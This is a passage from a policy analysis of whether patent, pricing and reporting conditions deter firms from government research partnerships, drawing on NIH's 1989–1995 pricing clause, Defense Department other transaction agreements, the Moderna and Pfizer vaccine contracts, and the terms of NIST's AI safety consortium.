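Other collaborations did fail. An NIH scientist working on safer epilepsy drugs could not get a company's patented compound. The company refused to provide it under a materials transfer agreement, a simple contract for sharing research samples, because it wanted rights to any new use NIH might discover, and those rights required a CRADA. The panel that heard this account was unsure whether the pricing clause caused the failure.

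NIH also prepared three case studies for the first panel, with invented names for the people, companies and compounds. The studies illustrate how negotiations could go, but they aren't evidence of how often negotiations went that way.

- NIH sought CRADAs with four companies to develop a vaccine. Three signed with the clause included. The fourth, a small firm that relied on venture capital, could not convince its investors that the government would leave its price alone.
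- A company with its own painkiller objected that a lower price for one use of the drug would pull down the price for all the others. It eventually accepted non-exclusive rights to any unexpected discovery, which kept the clause from applying. The talks and approvals took almost seven months, and the company's negotiator vowed never to attempt another CRADA.
- A large company accepted the clause after NIH added a sentence saying that it gave the government no authority to set the price.

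The painkiller company had the most to lose because it had brought its own valuable compound. The clause covered only new inventions, but a price concession on one use of the compound could have spread to intellectual property the company already owned. The drug companies that stopped screening compounds in 1962 had a similar worry about contamination. An AI developer that lets a government laboratory examine an unreleased model also brings its most valuable asset to the project.

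### The arguments before the 1994 panels

In July 1994, NIH convened its first panel, made up of government scientists and officials, company executives and academic administrators. After the pricing clause dominated that meeting, NIH convened a second panel in September and added representatives of patients and consumers.

Companies objected more to not knowing what they would owe than to paying the government. Regeneron said it could plan for a royalty because the cost was predictable, but it could not estimate the effect of a price review. One September panellist suggested that companies might pay significantly higher royalties in return for clearer terms. Love doubted that companies really wanted certainty, arguing that they would dislike a clear formula just as much if it produced lower prices.

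Patient groups mostly sided with the companies. Peter Staley, speaking for a subcommittee of the national task force on AIDS drugs, said that the clause had stifled collaboration and could delay treatments. Direct Action for Treatment Access claimed that a promising AIDS compound remained undeveloped at NIH because of the clause. The American Autoimmune Related Diseases Association wanted the clause out of the standard contract but thought NIH should be free to negotiate similar terms where they made sense.

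Consumer advocates defended the clause. Eleanor Lewis of the Government Purchasing Project argued that without it, drug prices would rise and so increase the cost of public health programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid. Consumer representatives on the September panel noted that NIH had never enforced the clause. They suspected that companies were mainly afraid of having to disclose their financial records.

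Love made the most detailed case for keeping the clause. He accepted that NIH might have to waive or soften it when a company owned the key patents or NIH had contributed little. But with ddI and Taxol, the government had paid for the early research, sponsored the clinical trials and controlled the rights, so it could have chosen the company that offered the lowest price. Love argued that the possible need for exceptions was no reason to drop the clause for drugs like these.

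What a company needed from NIH explains the clause's effects better than either side's general claims do. NIH used much the same standard clause whether a company wanted a nearly finished drug from NIH or brought its own compound. A company that wants such a drug will accept demanding terms to get it, but one with its own compound can take it to a university instead.

The September panel reached no agreement on what to do. No member defended the clause as written, and most wanted NIH at least to clarify it. The panel found no decline in the number of CRADAs but heard that some kinds of collaboration had become difficult or impossible to negotiate. It concluded that there was "as yet no proof" that the clause was an obstacle, only a perception that it was.

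### Why NIH removed it

Harold Varmus, who had succeeded Healy as director, announced the removal in April 1995. By then NIH had moved from perception to a firm conclusion: the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without a matching benefit to the public. NIH gave several reasons in its announcement:

- The clause discouraged companies from signing CRADAs and exclusive licences, and made some reluctant to share materials and advice with NIH scientists even outside those contracts.
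- No law required it, and the only other federal agency to use one was the Bureau of Mines.
- NIH's expertise was in biomedical research, and enforcing a pricing rule would have distracted it from that work.
- Companies already paid for government inventions through fees and royalties.
- Competition could hold prices down. NIH had, for example, arranged three separate CRADAs for vaccines against chlamydia.

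Varmus added that there was no use worrying about a product's price until the product existed. Only six products had come out of NIH's CRADAs, and none was under an exclusive licence. This supports his point that the clause had done little for patients. But it also means that no company had yet faced the standard price review on a CRADA product, so companies were reacting to a risk that had not yet become real, much as they do with march-in rights.

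The announcement included no new count of lost agreements. NIH relied on reports from its own scientists, testimony at the two meetings and the advice of three committees. The scientists' reports deserve the most weight because the scientists had no drug prices to protect. But they did want companies' compounds, and the clause made those harder to get.

### The dispute over the number of agreements

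The statistical argument came later. In 2021 comments on proposed federal patent rules, a group called Conservatives for Property Rights said that CRADAs had fallen from 42 in 1989 to an average of 32 a year over the next six years, then "immediately shot up" to 87 in 1996 and 153 in 1997.

Love (2021) replied on behalf of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for cheaper medicines, in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH*. He pointed out that in 1996 NIH introduced the materials CRADA, a new contract that resembles a materials transfer agreement. Love reproduces NIH's yearly figures, which list standard and materials CRADAs separately.

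| Fiscal year | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 (clause adopted) | 42 | – | 42 |
| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 |
| 1995 (clause removed) | 32 | – | 32 |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 |
| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 |

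Love is right about the headline claim. NIH signed 32 standard CRADAs in 1997, exactly the average under the clause.

The critics' use of 1989 as a baseline is also misleading. The programme was new in the late 1980s, and NIH signed 10 standard CRADAs in 1987, 20 in 1988 and 42 in 1989. Annual signings in the clause years were about a quarter below the 1989 figure, but a third above the 1987 to 1989 average of 24. NIH also adopted the clause in 1989 and had been raising it with companies since late 1987, so 1989 was not free of its influence. Critics could fairly reply that the programme had been doubling every year and stopped growing just as the clause arrived, but new programmes often grow quickly from a low base and then level off.

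Love's argument has a weakness too, because 1997 was a low year for standard CRADAs. NIH signed 160 of them from 1990 to 1994 and 201 from 1996 to 2000, an increase of 26%. If companies sign agreements independently of one another, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

There was probably a real increase of about 8 standard agreements a year after NIH removed the clause, far less than the jump from 32 to 153.

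Because NIH was also growing, Love divides the number of agreements by the agency's budget. By his figures, NIH signed about 3.5 standard CRADAs per billion dollars from 1990 to 1994 and 2.8 from 1996 to 2000. This adjustment may go too far, because CRADAs involve only NIH's own laboratories, which Love put at about a fifth of the agency's research budget in 1994. The number of partnerships those laboratories could form need not grow at the same rate as grants to universities.

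Materials CRADAs are harder to interpret. Love calls them essentially a rebranding of materials transfer agreements. If that is right, the 121 signed in 1997 are not evidence of the clause's effect. But the company with the epilepsy compound had refused a transfer agreement because it wanted rights to later discoveries. If the new contract offered such rights, some of the 121 may have been collaborations that could not have happened before. To find out how many, a researcher would need to know how many transfer agreements NIH signed before and after 1996, and whether the new contracts replaced them.

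### Other reasons the numbers might have changed

Companies had complaints about NIH besides the pricing clause. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group that strongly opposed the clause, objected that a CRADA had to pass at least six levels of review and that NIH had left senior posts in its technology transfer office vacant. Companies also wanted firmer rights to a licence at the start of a project. The July panel urged NIH to speed up its negotiations and reconsider its licensing policy. Any improvement on these points around 1995 would have raised the number of agreements with or without the pricing clause.

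The industry's fortunes also changed. An index of biotechnology shares that Love cites fell by more than half between the end of 1992 and the end of 1994, while Congress was debating health care reform and possible limits on drug prices. By the end of 2000 it had risen to almost eight times its 1994 level. Companies with more money and less fear of price controls might have signed more agreements even if NIH had kept the clause.

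The number of standard CRADAs signed each year has since varied much more, for reasons unrelated to the clause. NIH signed 22 in 2006 and 23 in 2007, fewer than in any year under the clause, and 93 in 2017. Because the number varies this much, an increase of about 8 a year is weak evidence about the clause's effect.

Companies also had good reason to exaggerate, because they wanted the clause gone and many feared that Congress would extend it to university research. The claims circulating in 1994 were often stronger than the data. The Congressional Research Service (1994), which advises Congress, wrote that fewer firms had been interested in working with NIH since it adopted the clause, and a lobby group repeated this to the July panel. Regeneron wrote in its letter that new CRADAs had fallen from 47 in 1992 to 26 in 1993, the worst year in the programme's history. NIH's figures show an increase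 from 30 to 41 over the same two years.

Regeneron's numbers may be accurate counts for a different 12-month period. The two-year totals are almost the same, 73 and 71, so the letter may have used calendar years, while NIH's fiscal year starts in October. If so, moving the start of the year by three months turns an increase of more than a third into a fall of nearly half. With so few agreements, one busy autumn can determine whether the clause appears to have attracted or repelled companies.

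A comparison with other agencies would have been more informative. NIH and the Department of Energy both ran human genome programmes in these years, but only NIH's CRADAs contained the clause. Comparing which companies signed with each agency before, during and after the period from 1989 to 1995 would have removed much of the effect of share prices and politics. A comparison within NIH would have been difficult because NIH put the clause in "essentially all" of its exclusive licences and CRADAs, according to Antiviral Agents Bulletin's *PHS/NIH Abandons "Reasonable Pricing" Licensing/CRADA Policy* (1995).

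### Fewer agreements and lost research

The number of agreements can stay the same even if NIH loses most of what it wanted from the programme. Suppose NIH signs 32 agreements one year, eight of them with companies that bring promising drugs. If those eight companies refuse the next year and eight others sign up to test laboratory equipment, the total is still 32. The total is also the same whether one company signs five contracts or five companies sign one each.

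NIH officials told the September panel that the mix of CRADAs might have changed even though the number had not fallen. Regeneron claimed that most of the new CRADAs did not involve drug development. A breakdown by type of research would have tested that claim.

The mix of collaborations matters because a few projects produce most of the value. NIH had earned $73 million in royalties since 1986, mostly from a small number of technologies such as an AIDS test kit and a hepatitis vaccine. Losing one such collaboration could outweigh gaining a dozen minor ones, and the yearly totals would not show it.

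However, the research was not always lost when a company refused the clause. The clause did not apply to the more than $7 billion a year that NIH gave to universities and other outside institutions, so a company that disliked it could work on the same disease with a university scientist, often one whom NIH was also funding. Regeneron did this on a large scale. The loss then fell mainly on NIH's own laboratories, and on patients only if those laboratories had skills that universities lacked. Because companies leave more readily when they have an easy alternative, the clause is also a poor guide to programmes where they have no alternative.

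The evidence supports only part of the critics' case, that the clause kept some large companies out of NIH's laboratories and made others harder to deal with. The agreement counts don't show how much research was lost as a result, or even whether the loss was large.

### Access plans

The September 1994 panel came closest to agreeing on a different proposal, under which a company would submit a plan for making its product available to patients, just as it already submitted a plan for bringing it to market. Supporters hoped this would replace an open-ended price review with commitments the company wrote itself. But consumer representatives warned that free or discounted drugs for some patients would mean higher prices for the rest, and nobody could say who would check or enforce the plans.

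NIH returned to the idea in 2024, when it published a draft policy that would require companies licensing inventions from its own laboratories to plan for making the resulting products accessible and affordable. Love expected considerable opposition. In his comments he urged NIH to make the pledges enforceable, allow waivers, and charge higher royalties on licences without a plan. The last suggestion resembles Gans and Murray's choice of two grants, because a company could pay more to avoid the condition and its choice would reveal how much it disliked the condition.

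An earlier case suggests that companies will accept even a firm price condition if they get enough in return. The cancer drug cisplatin came out of NIH-funded university research, and Research Corporation licensed it to Bristol-Myers. In 1982 Research Corporation asked the government to extend the company's exclusive rights by seven years. Five generic manufacturers objected and offered to make the drug under non-exclusive licences. In November 1983 the government granted a five-year extension, on condition that Bristol-Myers cut the price by 30% and put $35 million into independent research. The company accepted, knowing exactly what the condition would cost and what the extra years of sales were worth.

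## US contracts with negotiable patent terms: defence and Covid-19 vaccines

NIH asked every company to accept much the same pricing clause, whatever the company contributed. The Department of Defense can instead negotiate patent and data terms with each firm through an "other transaction", a binding agreement outside the standard procurement and grant rules. If standard conditions keep useful firms away, these agreements should attract some of them. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that over $18 billion was committed through them for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016.

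### What a firm no longer has to accept

The name comes from the 1958 law that created NASA and let it sign contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions". In 1989 Congress gave a temporary version of this power to DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency. It later made the power permanent and extended it to the whole department. DARPA's first agreement paid $4 million to a start-up that later designed a very fast gallium arsenide microchip, according to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025).

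Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, published in 2019, lists the laws that fall away. The ones that matter most to a commercial firm are these:

| Standard rule | What it asks of a firm | Under an other transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bayh-Dole Act | A government licence and march-in rights on funded inventions | Negotiable |
| Defence data-rights clauses | Government rights in technical data and software | Negotiable |
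| Cost Accounting Standards | Accounts kept in a form that the government prescribes | Do not apply |
| Truth in Negotiations Act | Detailed cost and pricing data before signing | Does not apply |
| Competition in Contracting Act | An open competition for the work | Does not apply, but the agency must hold a competition where practicable |

Ordinary defence contracts protect some background intellectual property. Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property and Technical Data in DOD Acquisitions* explains that a firm that developed an item entirely with private money can usually stop the Department of Defense from releasing the technical data. A firm with mixed funding has to prove which money paid for what.

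Accounting may be the larger obstacle. An industry representative quoted by the Congressional Research Service said that a compliant accounting system can cost millions of dollars to set up and run. This expense is part of *C*, the cost of compliance in the formula for a firm's decision.

The agency can still request almost any term, including a licence, march-in rights, regular reports or a share of later income, but the firm can refuse or bargain. Laws on trade secrets, freedom of information and public spending continue to apply, and under agreements that pay more than $5 million, the firm generally has to let GAO examine its records.

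Other transactions are not always loose contracts. In 2004, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, reviewed a large Army agreement with Boeing and found that many of its clauses mirrored the standard ones. A count of other transactions shows how often officials were free to relax the terms, but a researcher would have to read the agreements to find out whether they did.

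Congress created and expanded this authority because the department had lost influence over new technology. US defence research fell from more than a third of the world's research and development in 1960 to 3.7% in 2016. Firms with large commercial markets no longer needed military money, and some avoided it because they did not want to give up intellectual property or follow the procurement rules. GAO told Congress in 2001 that other transactions and the Bayh-Dole Act were the two ways to deal with such concerns. Lawyers have promoted other transactions to clients on the same basis. Kelly (2019), in *IP Rights Under NASA and DoD*, calls the agreements "catnip for technology companies" that want to protect the intellectual property they already own.

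The preference has since become official policy. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made other transactions the default for projects on the department's dedicated software track, and an executive order the next month directed the department to prefer them more widely. According to MITRE's *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (2026), the emphasis on them is still increasing. The department used them for its 2025 agreements with frontier AI developers.

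### The reasons twelve companies gave

For GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017), auditors interviewed 12 innovative companies that did not typically sell to the Defense Department. They chose the companies by size, by how much defence business each had and by the type of technology it made. The companies named six things that deterred them:

- the complexity of the department's process;
- concerns about intellectual property rights;
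- unstable budgets;
- contract terms that only the government uses;
- long contracting timelines;
- an inexperienced contracting workforce.

Intellectual property comes second in GAO's table, but GAO does not present the table as a ranking, and its summary does not give the number of companies that raised each point. The interviews therefore show that intellectual property was a concern for firms of this kind, but not that it mattered more than the paperwork or the wait.

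The only comparison with figures concerns paperwork, which comes before any discussion of who owns an invention. A company studied its own costs and found that a proposal for a defence contract took 25 full-time employees 12 months and cost millions of dollars, while a commercial contract for a similar product took three part-time employees two months and cost thousands. The defence proposal therefore took 300 person-months of work, compared with at most six for the commercial contract.

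The twelve companies GAO interviewed are too few to represent the technology industry, and GAO chose them for variety. They also had some incentive to complain, because Congress was rewriting the procurement rules at the time. The interviews are still better evidence than the comments on march-in rights, because these companies described work they had priced or turned down.

The six reasons make it hard to use other transactions as a test of patent terms. A single other transaction can soften the patent clause, remove the accounting rules, simplify the process and shorten the wait. If a firm signs one after years of avoiding the Pentagon, the patent clause may not have influenced its decision.

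### Who received the money

The law allows a prototype agreement if at least one of four conditions is met: a non-traditional contractor or non-profit research institution takes part "to a significant extent"; every significant participant is a small business or a non-traditional contractor; parties outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost; or a senior official certifies that the circumstances are exceptional. Most published figures on participation count how often agencies relied on the first condition.

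A non-traditional contractor is any organisation that has gone a year without defence work subject to the full accounting standards. It can be large, established and familiar with government. Microsoft and the drug company AstraZeneca both qualify. From 2021 to 2024, Microsoft received $1.7 billion through other transactions and AstraZeneca received $1.5 billion.

The published measures give very different impressions of how well the agreements have worked:

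| Fiscal years | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–2001 | Traditional contractors' share of money in 209 prototype agreements | 95% of $5.7 billion |
| 2015–2017 | Non-traditional contractors' share of new agreements | 66% |
| 2016–2018 | Awards and funding changes with significant participation by a non-traditional firm or non-profit | 88% of 1,250 |
| 2021–2024 | Money in agreements with significant non-traditional participation | 94% of $62.9 billion |
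| 2021–2023 | Projects led by a non-traditional firm in four consortia | About 50% to 60% |

The first row comes from the Defense Department's inspector general, who concluded that the agreements had not attracted many new firms. The second comes from the news outlet Federal News Network, which also found that traditional contractors held $20.8 billion of the agreements' value and non-traditional ones $7.4 billion. Non-traditional contractors therefore had two-thirds of the agreements but about a quarter of the money. Together, those sums are much larger than the $7.2 billion that GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2019) counts as committed from 2016 to 2018, probably because they include the maximum value of agreements that the department had barely begun to spend on. A consortium manager disputed the outlet's figures and said that 88% of the money awarded to his group had gone to non-traditional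 firms as lead contractors.

The 94% figure is the newest and the least informative. It mostly shows that officials complied with the law, because significant participation by a non-traditional firm is the most common legal ground for using the agreement. The department's guidance also lets officials decide what counts as "significant". Under that guidance, a firm can qualify by supplying one key technology, and officials should not set a minimum share of cost or labour.

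Traditional contractors have an incentive to include a non-traditional firm, because without one they normally have to raise a third of the project's cost from non-federal sources. Lockheed Martin did so on a $17.5 million agreement to build prototype sensors for unmanned aircraft, using its own research funds and contributions in kind. Of eight new agreements that Lockheed Martin and the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne received from 2016 to 2018, four involved a non-traditional firm or non-profit and four involved cost sharing. A partner brought in to avoid the cost share may do important work or very little, and the central database records both the same way.

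About $59 billion therefore went to agreements in which a non-traditional firm had a significant part, but the department cannot tell how much of that money those firms received, as either lead contractors or subcontractors. Half of the spending on prototypes goes through consortia, groups of organisations that sign up to hear about projects in one field and compete for them. For years the database recorded only the company managing each consortium. One of these companies, Advanced Technology International, is listed as the recipient of $15.5 billion, most of which it passed on to members.

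Consortium records are more useful because they separate membership from participation. In the four consortia that GAO examined in 2025, non-traditional firms made up 80% to 85% of the members but led only about 50% to 60% of the projects. The share was higher in an earlier consortium for countering weapons of mass destruction, where non-traditional firms led 37 of the 44 projects by March 2019 and were subcontractors to traditional firms on the other seven.

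Leading half the projects in a consortium is real participation, and very different from what the inspector general found in the 1990s. Several non-traditional companies told the Congressional Research Service that the agreements made them more likely to work with the department. An official at the Space Development Agency, which buys military satellites, told GAO that the agency's agreements had helped it attract and keep firms that would not otherwise have worked with the agency.

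The evidence does not include a measure of what the same firms would have done under standard contracts. Investors put a great deal of money into space, drone and AI companies after 2015, and the Defense Department opened an outreach office for such firms that year, so more of them would probably have sought military work even under standard contracts.

A better test may come when prototypes go into production. Of 18 weapon programmes that GAO examined, ten had switched or planned to switch from other transaction agreements to standard contracts. Officials wanted more insight into costs and more protection against overpaying. A firm that joined because of the looser terms must then decide whether to accept stricter ones for the same customer and product. Army officials told GAO that their choice of contract would depend partly on whether their non-traditional suppliers were willing and able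 to switch.

If many suppliers dropped out at that point, it would be strong evidence that standard terms deter firms, but not that patent terms in particular do. Nobody can yet count the suppliers that drop out. The department's report to Congress for 2023 listed 48 standard production contracts that had grown out of prototype agreements, but GAO found that only seven were standard production contracts. Congress told the department to set up a process by December 2025 for tracking awards to non-traditional firms.

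### The Air Force's open topics

In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied Air Force awards to small businesses. Their study has a comparison group, which the figures on other transaction agreements lack.

The Air Force gives research awards to small firms through a federal programme called Small Business Innovation Research. Traditionally it publishes conventional topics, each describing a technology it wants, such as a particular kind of sensor. In 2018 it also began to run open topics, under which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might use, including a product it was already developing for commercial customers.

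Howell and her colleagues first compared the applicants and found that open topics drew younger, smaller firms with less history of winning defence research awards. This selection effect was in the direction the Air Force wanted.

They then asked how winning an award affected a firm. Evaluators score every proposal, and the Air Force funds those above a cut-off. Firms just above and just below the cut-off are likely to be much alike, so any later difference between them is probably the result of the award. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because the winners probably had better ideas to begin with.

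Firms that narrowly won open awards were more likely than firms that narrowly missed them to attract venture capital, win later defence contracts outside the small-business programme, and obtain patents. Conventional awards had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes, but they did raise a firm's chance of winning another small-business award. This suggests that the conventional system had been supporting a set of firms that specialised in applying to it.

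The study compares two kinds of award that differed in how open the topic was. Winners of both worked under the same federal rules on inventions and data, so the results cannot show whether those rules deterred anyone. They do show that an agency can change who applies without changing its patent terms. Researchers who attribute new applicants to softer patent terms therefore have to check whether the agency also changed what it was asking for.

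The first open awards were also smaller and shorter than conventional ones, at roughly $50,000 for three months of work, and the Air Force promoted them to start-ups. Some of the change in applicants may therefore have come from the lighter commitment or the publicity rather than from openness. The cut-off design measures the effect of an award on firms close to the cut-off, so it provides less evidence about the strongest applicants. The programme is also closed to large companies, so it provides no direct evidence about frontier developers.

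### Moderna and Pfizer in 2020

Moderna and Pfizer developed very similar Covid-19 vaccines, both based on messenger RNA, and began their large final-stage trials on the same day, 27 July 2020. Moderna took US government money to pay for development, while Pfizer did not.

By then the patent terms of emergency research were in dispute. Love's group, Knowledge Ecology International, warned that march-in rights and the government's free licence might not exist for vaccines, because several agencies were funding the work through other transactions (KEI, 2020). It said many people expected those rights to keep vaccines affordable.

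Moderna's development money came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a US health agency that pays for medicines needed in emergencies. BARDA committed up to $483 million in April 2020 and raised the total to as much as $955 million in July. Pfizer's agreement, signed in July, was an advance purchase, meaning a promise to buy a product that does not exist yet. The government would pay for 100 million doses only after regulators had cleared the vaccine and Pfizer had delivered them, so Pfizer would receive nothing if the vaccine failed.

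| | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|
| US development money | Up to $955 million | None |
| First US purchase | Up to $1.525 billion for 100 million doses | $1.95 billion for 100 million doses |
| Contract type | Standard procurement contracts | Other transaction, through a consortium |
| Patent terms | Moderna keeps title; the government has a licence and march-in rights on funded inventions | No march-in rights |
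| Reporting | Regular progress reports on the funded research | No development contract to report on |
| Revenue in 2019 | $60 million | $51.8 billion |

Pfizer avoided the usual patent conditions in two ways. It used no US money for research, so there were few funded inventions for the conditions to cover, and it sold its doses under a type of agreement that let the two sides omit the conditions. National Public Radio examined the redacted contract in November 2020 and reported that it lacked march-in rights.

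Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, explained the decision on the CBS programme *Face the Nation* in September 2020. He said he had wanted "to liberate our scientists from any bureaucracy", because those who provide public money want to see how the work is progressing and ask for reports. He also said he wanted to keep Pfizer out of politics; the presidential election was two months away. He put Pfizer's own spending on Covid-19 at $1.5 billion or more and said losing it would be painful but would not break the company.

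Bourla did not mention patents in the interview. His reasons resemble the complaints about process that GAO heard from its 12 companies, and they concern the burden of compliance rather than the risk of losing an invention. However, a chief executive on television during a pandemic would have been unlikely to say that he was protecting his patents. The interview is good evidence that reporting and political exposure bothered him, but it does little to rule out concern about patents.

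Pfizer's choice of contract is a little more informative. An other transaction agreement can pay for development as well as doses, so Pfizer could have asked for research money on softer patent terms, but it chose to take none. This suggests that patents were not the only obstacle, unless Pfizer's lawyers expected the negotiation to take longer than the company was willing to wait.

### What else explains the difference

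Moderna and Pfizer differed in much more than their attitude to conditions. BARDA's $955 million was nearly 16 times Moderna's 2019 revenue, but only about a week of Pfizer's. Moderna had never brought a product to market or run a final-stage trial. It also already had close ties to the government, as NIH scientists had helped design its vaccine and ran the first trial, and DARPA had supported its earlier work. Another federal contract therefore added relatively little new exposure for Moderna, whereas Pfizer would have had to admit officials to a project they had no part in.

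Wealth alone cannot explain why Pfizer refused federal development funding in 2020, because other rich companies accepted it. Johnson & Johnson had higher revenue than Pfizer and took about $456 million from BARDA towards its own vaccine. Its managers faced much the same public scrutiny and the same election, so Pfizer's refusal looks like a decision by its own leadership rather than an inevitable response from the industry.

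Public money from other governments did support the vaccine's development, through Pfizer's partner, the German company BioNTech. BioNTech had invented the vaccine, and in April 2020 the two companies agreed to share development costs equally, with Pfizer paying BioNTech's half at first and recovering it later. In June the European Investment Bank, which belongs to the member states of the European Union, agreed to lend BioNTech up to €100 million, and in September the German government awarded the company up to €375 million.

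The German grant cannot have decided the matter by itself, since it came two months after Pfizer signed its US agreement, though it may have been expected earlier. Pfizer had also already committed to paying the early costs. But saying that "Pfizer took no development money" is accurate only about Pfizer's dealings with the United States. It is misleading about the vaccine, because the German grant helped fund its development.

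Moderna's signature on a funding agreement is uncertain evidence of how far the company complied with the conditions. In August 2020, Knowledge Ecology International reported that it had searched more than 100 Moderna patents and found none that acknowledged federal support, although DARPA had funded the company earlier. The search did not establish which inventions came from DARPA's money, so it does not prove that Moderna broke the rules.

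US regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's a week later. Federal conditions did not visibly slow Moderna down, and Pfizer's work did not visibly suffer without them. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any condition, because it has only one firm on each side and the two differed in many other ways. It is most useful as an example of a large firm, Pfizer, that wanted to sell to the government but declined its funding and publicly explained why.

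### Buying the result instead of funding the research

An advance purchase can replace a research grant because it changes what the government needs from the firm. An agency that pays for research in stages needs progress reports, since it may be paying for work that is going badly. If it pays on delivery instead, the firm bears that risk. The agency also has a weaker claim to the inventions, because the firm risked its own money to make them.

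In return, the government may pay a higher price and get less access to the firm's knowledge. Pfizer charged $19.50 a dose and Moderna $15.25. If the full $955 million of development money is added to Moderna's first 100 million doses, they cost $24.80 each, so Pfizer's were cheaper on that order. Spread over the larger orders that came later, the development money would add much less to each dose. The United States also bought Pfizer's doses without the right to have another company make them.

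Advance purchase also needs a test of success that both sides trust. For a vaccine, the test was a decision by the Food and Drug Administration after a trial in tens of thousands of people. In AI safety, a government could order a tool that detects a specified kind of model failure and pay if the tool passes an agreed trial. An order for a method that keeps future models safe would be much harder to write, because no regulator has an accepted trial for that. If officials want to examine an unreleased model, payment on delivery would not remove the firm's main objection, because the firm would still have to give them access.

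Payment on delivery also favours firms that can afford to wait for it. Moderna had about $1.3 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2019 and raised about the same amount by selling shares in May 2020. Together, these funds might have covered a large trial, but the share sale came a month after BARDA's first commitment, and investors may have been more willing to buy because the government was already paying.

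## US government AI testing: the NIST consortium and agreements with developers

An advance order for a safe AI model would need a safety test that both the government and the seller accept. In November 2023 NIST invited organisations to join a consortium to work on the measurement methods behind such tests. The intellectual property terms in the consortium's contract are, on paper, harsher than those drug companies refused in 1962 and 1993. More than 600 organisations still expressed interest, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all became members. To test unreleased models, however, the government made separate agreements with individual developers, and the texts of these agreements are largely unpublished.

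### The terms of the 2023 agreement

NIST first called the group the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium. Each member signs a CRADA, the type of joint research contract that NIH used with drug companies. The 2023 version contains these terms:

| Subject | What a member accepts |
|---|---|
| Money | No federal funding, and a fee of $1,000 a year |
| Inventions | Dedication to the public domain, so that anyone can use them free |
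| Government licence | Free use of results by the government |
| Research results | Exchange with other members, and joint publication after a 30-day review |
| Records | Possible disclosure under freedom-of-information law |
| Legal claims | A duty to indemnify the government |
| Amendments | The same changes for every member |
| Ownership | Termination if the member comes under foreign control |

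The public-domain rule is the most severe condition because it prevents anyone from becoming the only seller of something the consortium invents. Under NIH's pricing clause, a company could still become the only seller of a drug if it could justify the price. The government licence adds little burden for members, since the government can use a public-domain invention anyway. It would matter mainly for results that are not inventions, such as software.

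The publication rule is also stricter than NIST's usual practice. NIST's general guidance on CRADAs allows its lead researcher to protect results for up to a year, and a laboratory director to withhold them for up to five years in extraordinary cases. Thirty days gives a firm time to check a draft for confidential material, but not to develop a product before rivals read about it.

Freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. But officials decide what qualifies, and a court may overrule them, so a cautious firm would avoid giving NIST sensitive documents.

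Members cannot negotiate these terms individually. This seems to be normal for NIST's consortia, since NIST's CRADA for another consortium, announced in May 2026, also binds members to common terms. The rule on foreign control applies to changes of ownership and did not keep out foreign organisations. The Australian design-software company Canva and the Canadian AI developer Cohere were both founding members.

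### Why firms accepted them

According to the agreement, members do not intend to make any inventions, and each member chooses what to contribute. These two provisions remove most of what a firm would lose under the other terms. A firm loses exclusive rights to anything it invents in the consortium, but it can avoid inventing anything valuable there. In the formula for a firm's decision, *p* is therefore close to 1 and *L* is close to zero.

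In 1962, the drug companies could not take part without screening compounds. An AI developer, however, can join the NIST consortium and send an employee to discuss what makes a benchmark reliable without showing anyone a model.

Merck and Pfizer both reportedly refused new CRADAs over NIH's pricing clause, yet Pfizer was a founding member of the NIST consortium, and a Merck company was on the member list in October 2026. The thirty-year gap and changes in management may explain part of the difference, but neither company was bringing NIST a drug, and a firm can reject one CRADA and accept a harsher one if it has less at stake.

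Compliance is also cheap for a large company. A developer that lent the consortium a tenth of the time of an employee who costs $400,000 a year would spend $40,000 on staff time, plus the $1,000 fee. That would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer but a noticeable one for a charity with five staff. If the terms deterred anyone in 2023, they more likely deterred small organisations than OpenAI.

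In return, members gain influence over standards. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) tied the work to the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide to identifying and managing AI risks. Customers and regulators may later adopt methods that begin as voluntary guidance. A developer that helps write them can argue against tests its products would fail, and will at least know about those tests in advance. Adobe hinted at this commercial interest in a member statement published by NIST, which argued that AI systems must earn trust to be commercially viable. Companies write such statements for publicity, so they are weak evidence of motive, but this one fits what Adobe stood to gain.

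The 600 letters of interest that NIST received between November 2023 and mid-January 2024 overstate how popular its terms were, because the letters were not binding. In the original notice in the Federal Register (2023), NIST said it would make the CRADA template available to qualifying applicants, so some organisations may have written before reading it. Fewer than half of those that wrote became members. NIST has not published how many it rejected or how many withdrew after seeing the contract. The number that withdrew would be more useful for judging whether the terms put organisations off.

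### Who joined and what they contributed

The first member list, from February 2024, has about 220 names (NIST, 2024). Besides the five developers already mentioned, it includes Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI, then less than a year old, was the most prominent US developer missing. No public record shows whether it refused, never applied or was still completing the paperwork. Mistral, the leading French developer, and the Chinese developers were also missing.

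The current list, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, includes xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI. It still does not include Mistral or the Chinese developers. Nearly every leading US developer is therefore a member, but membership does not mean that a developer participates.

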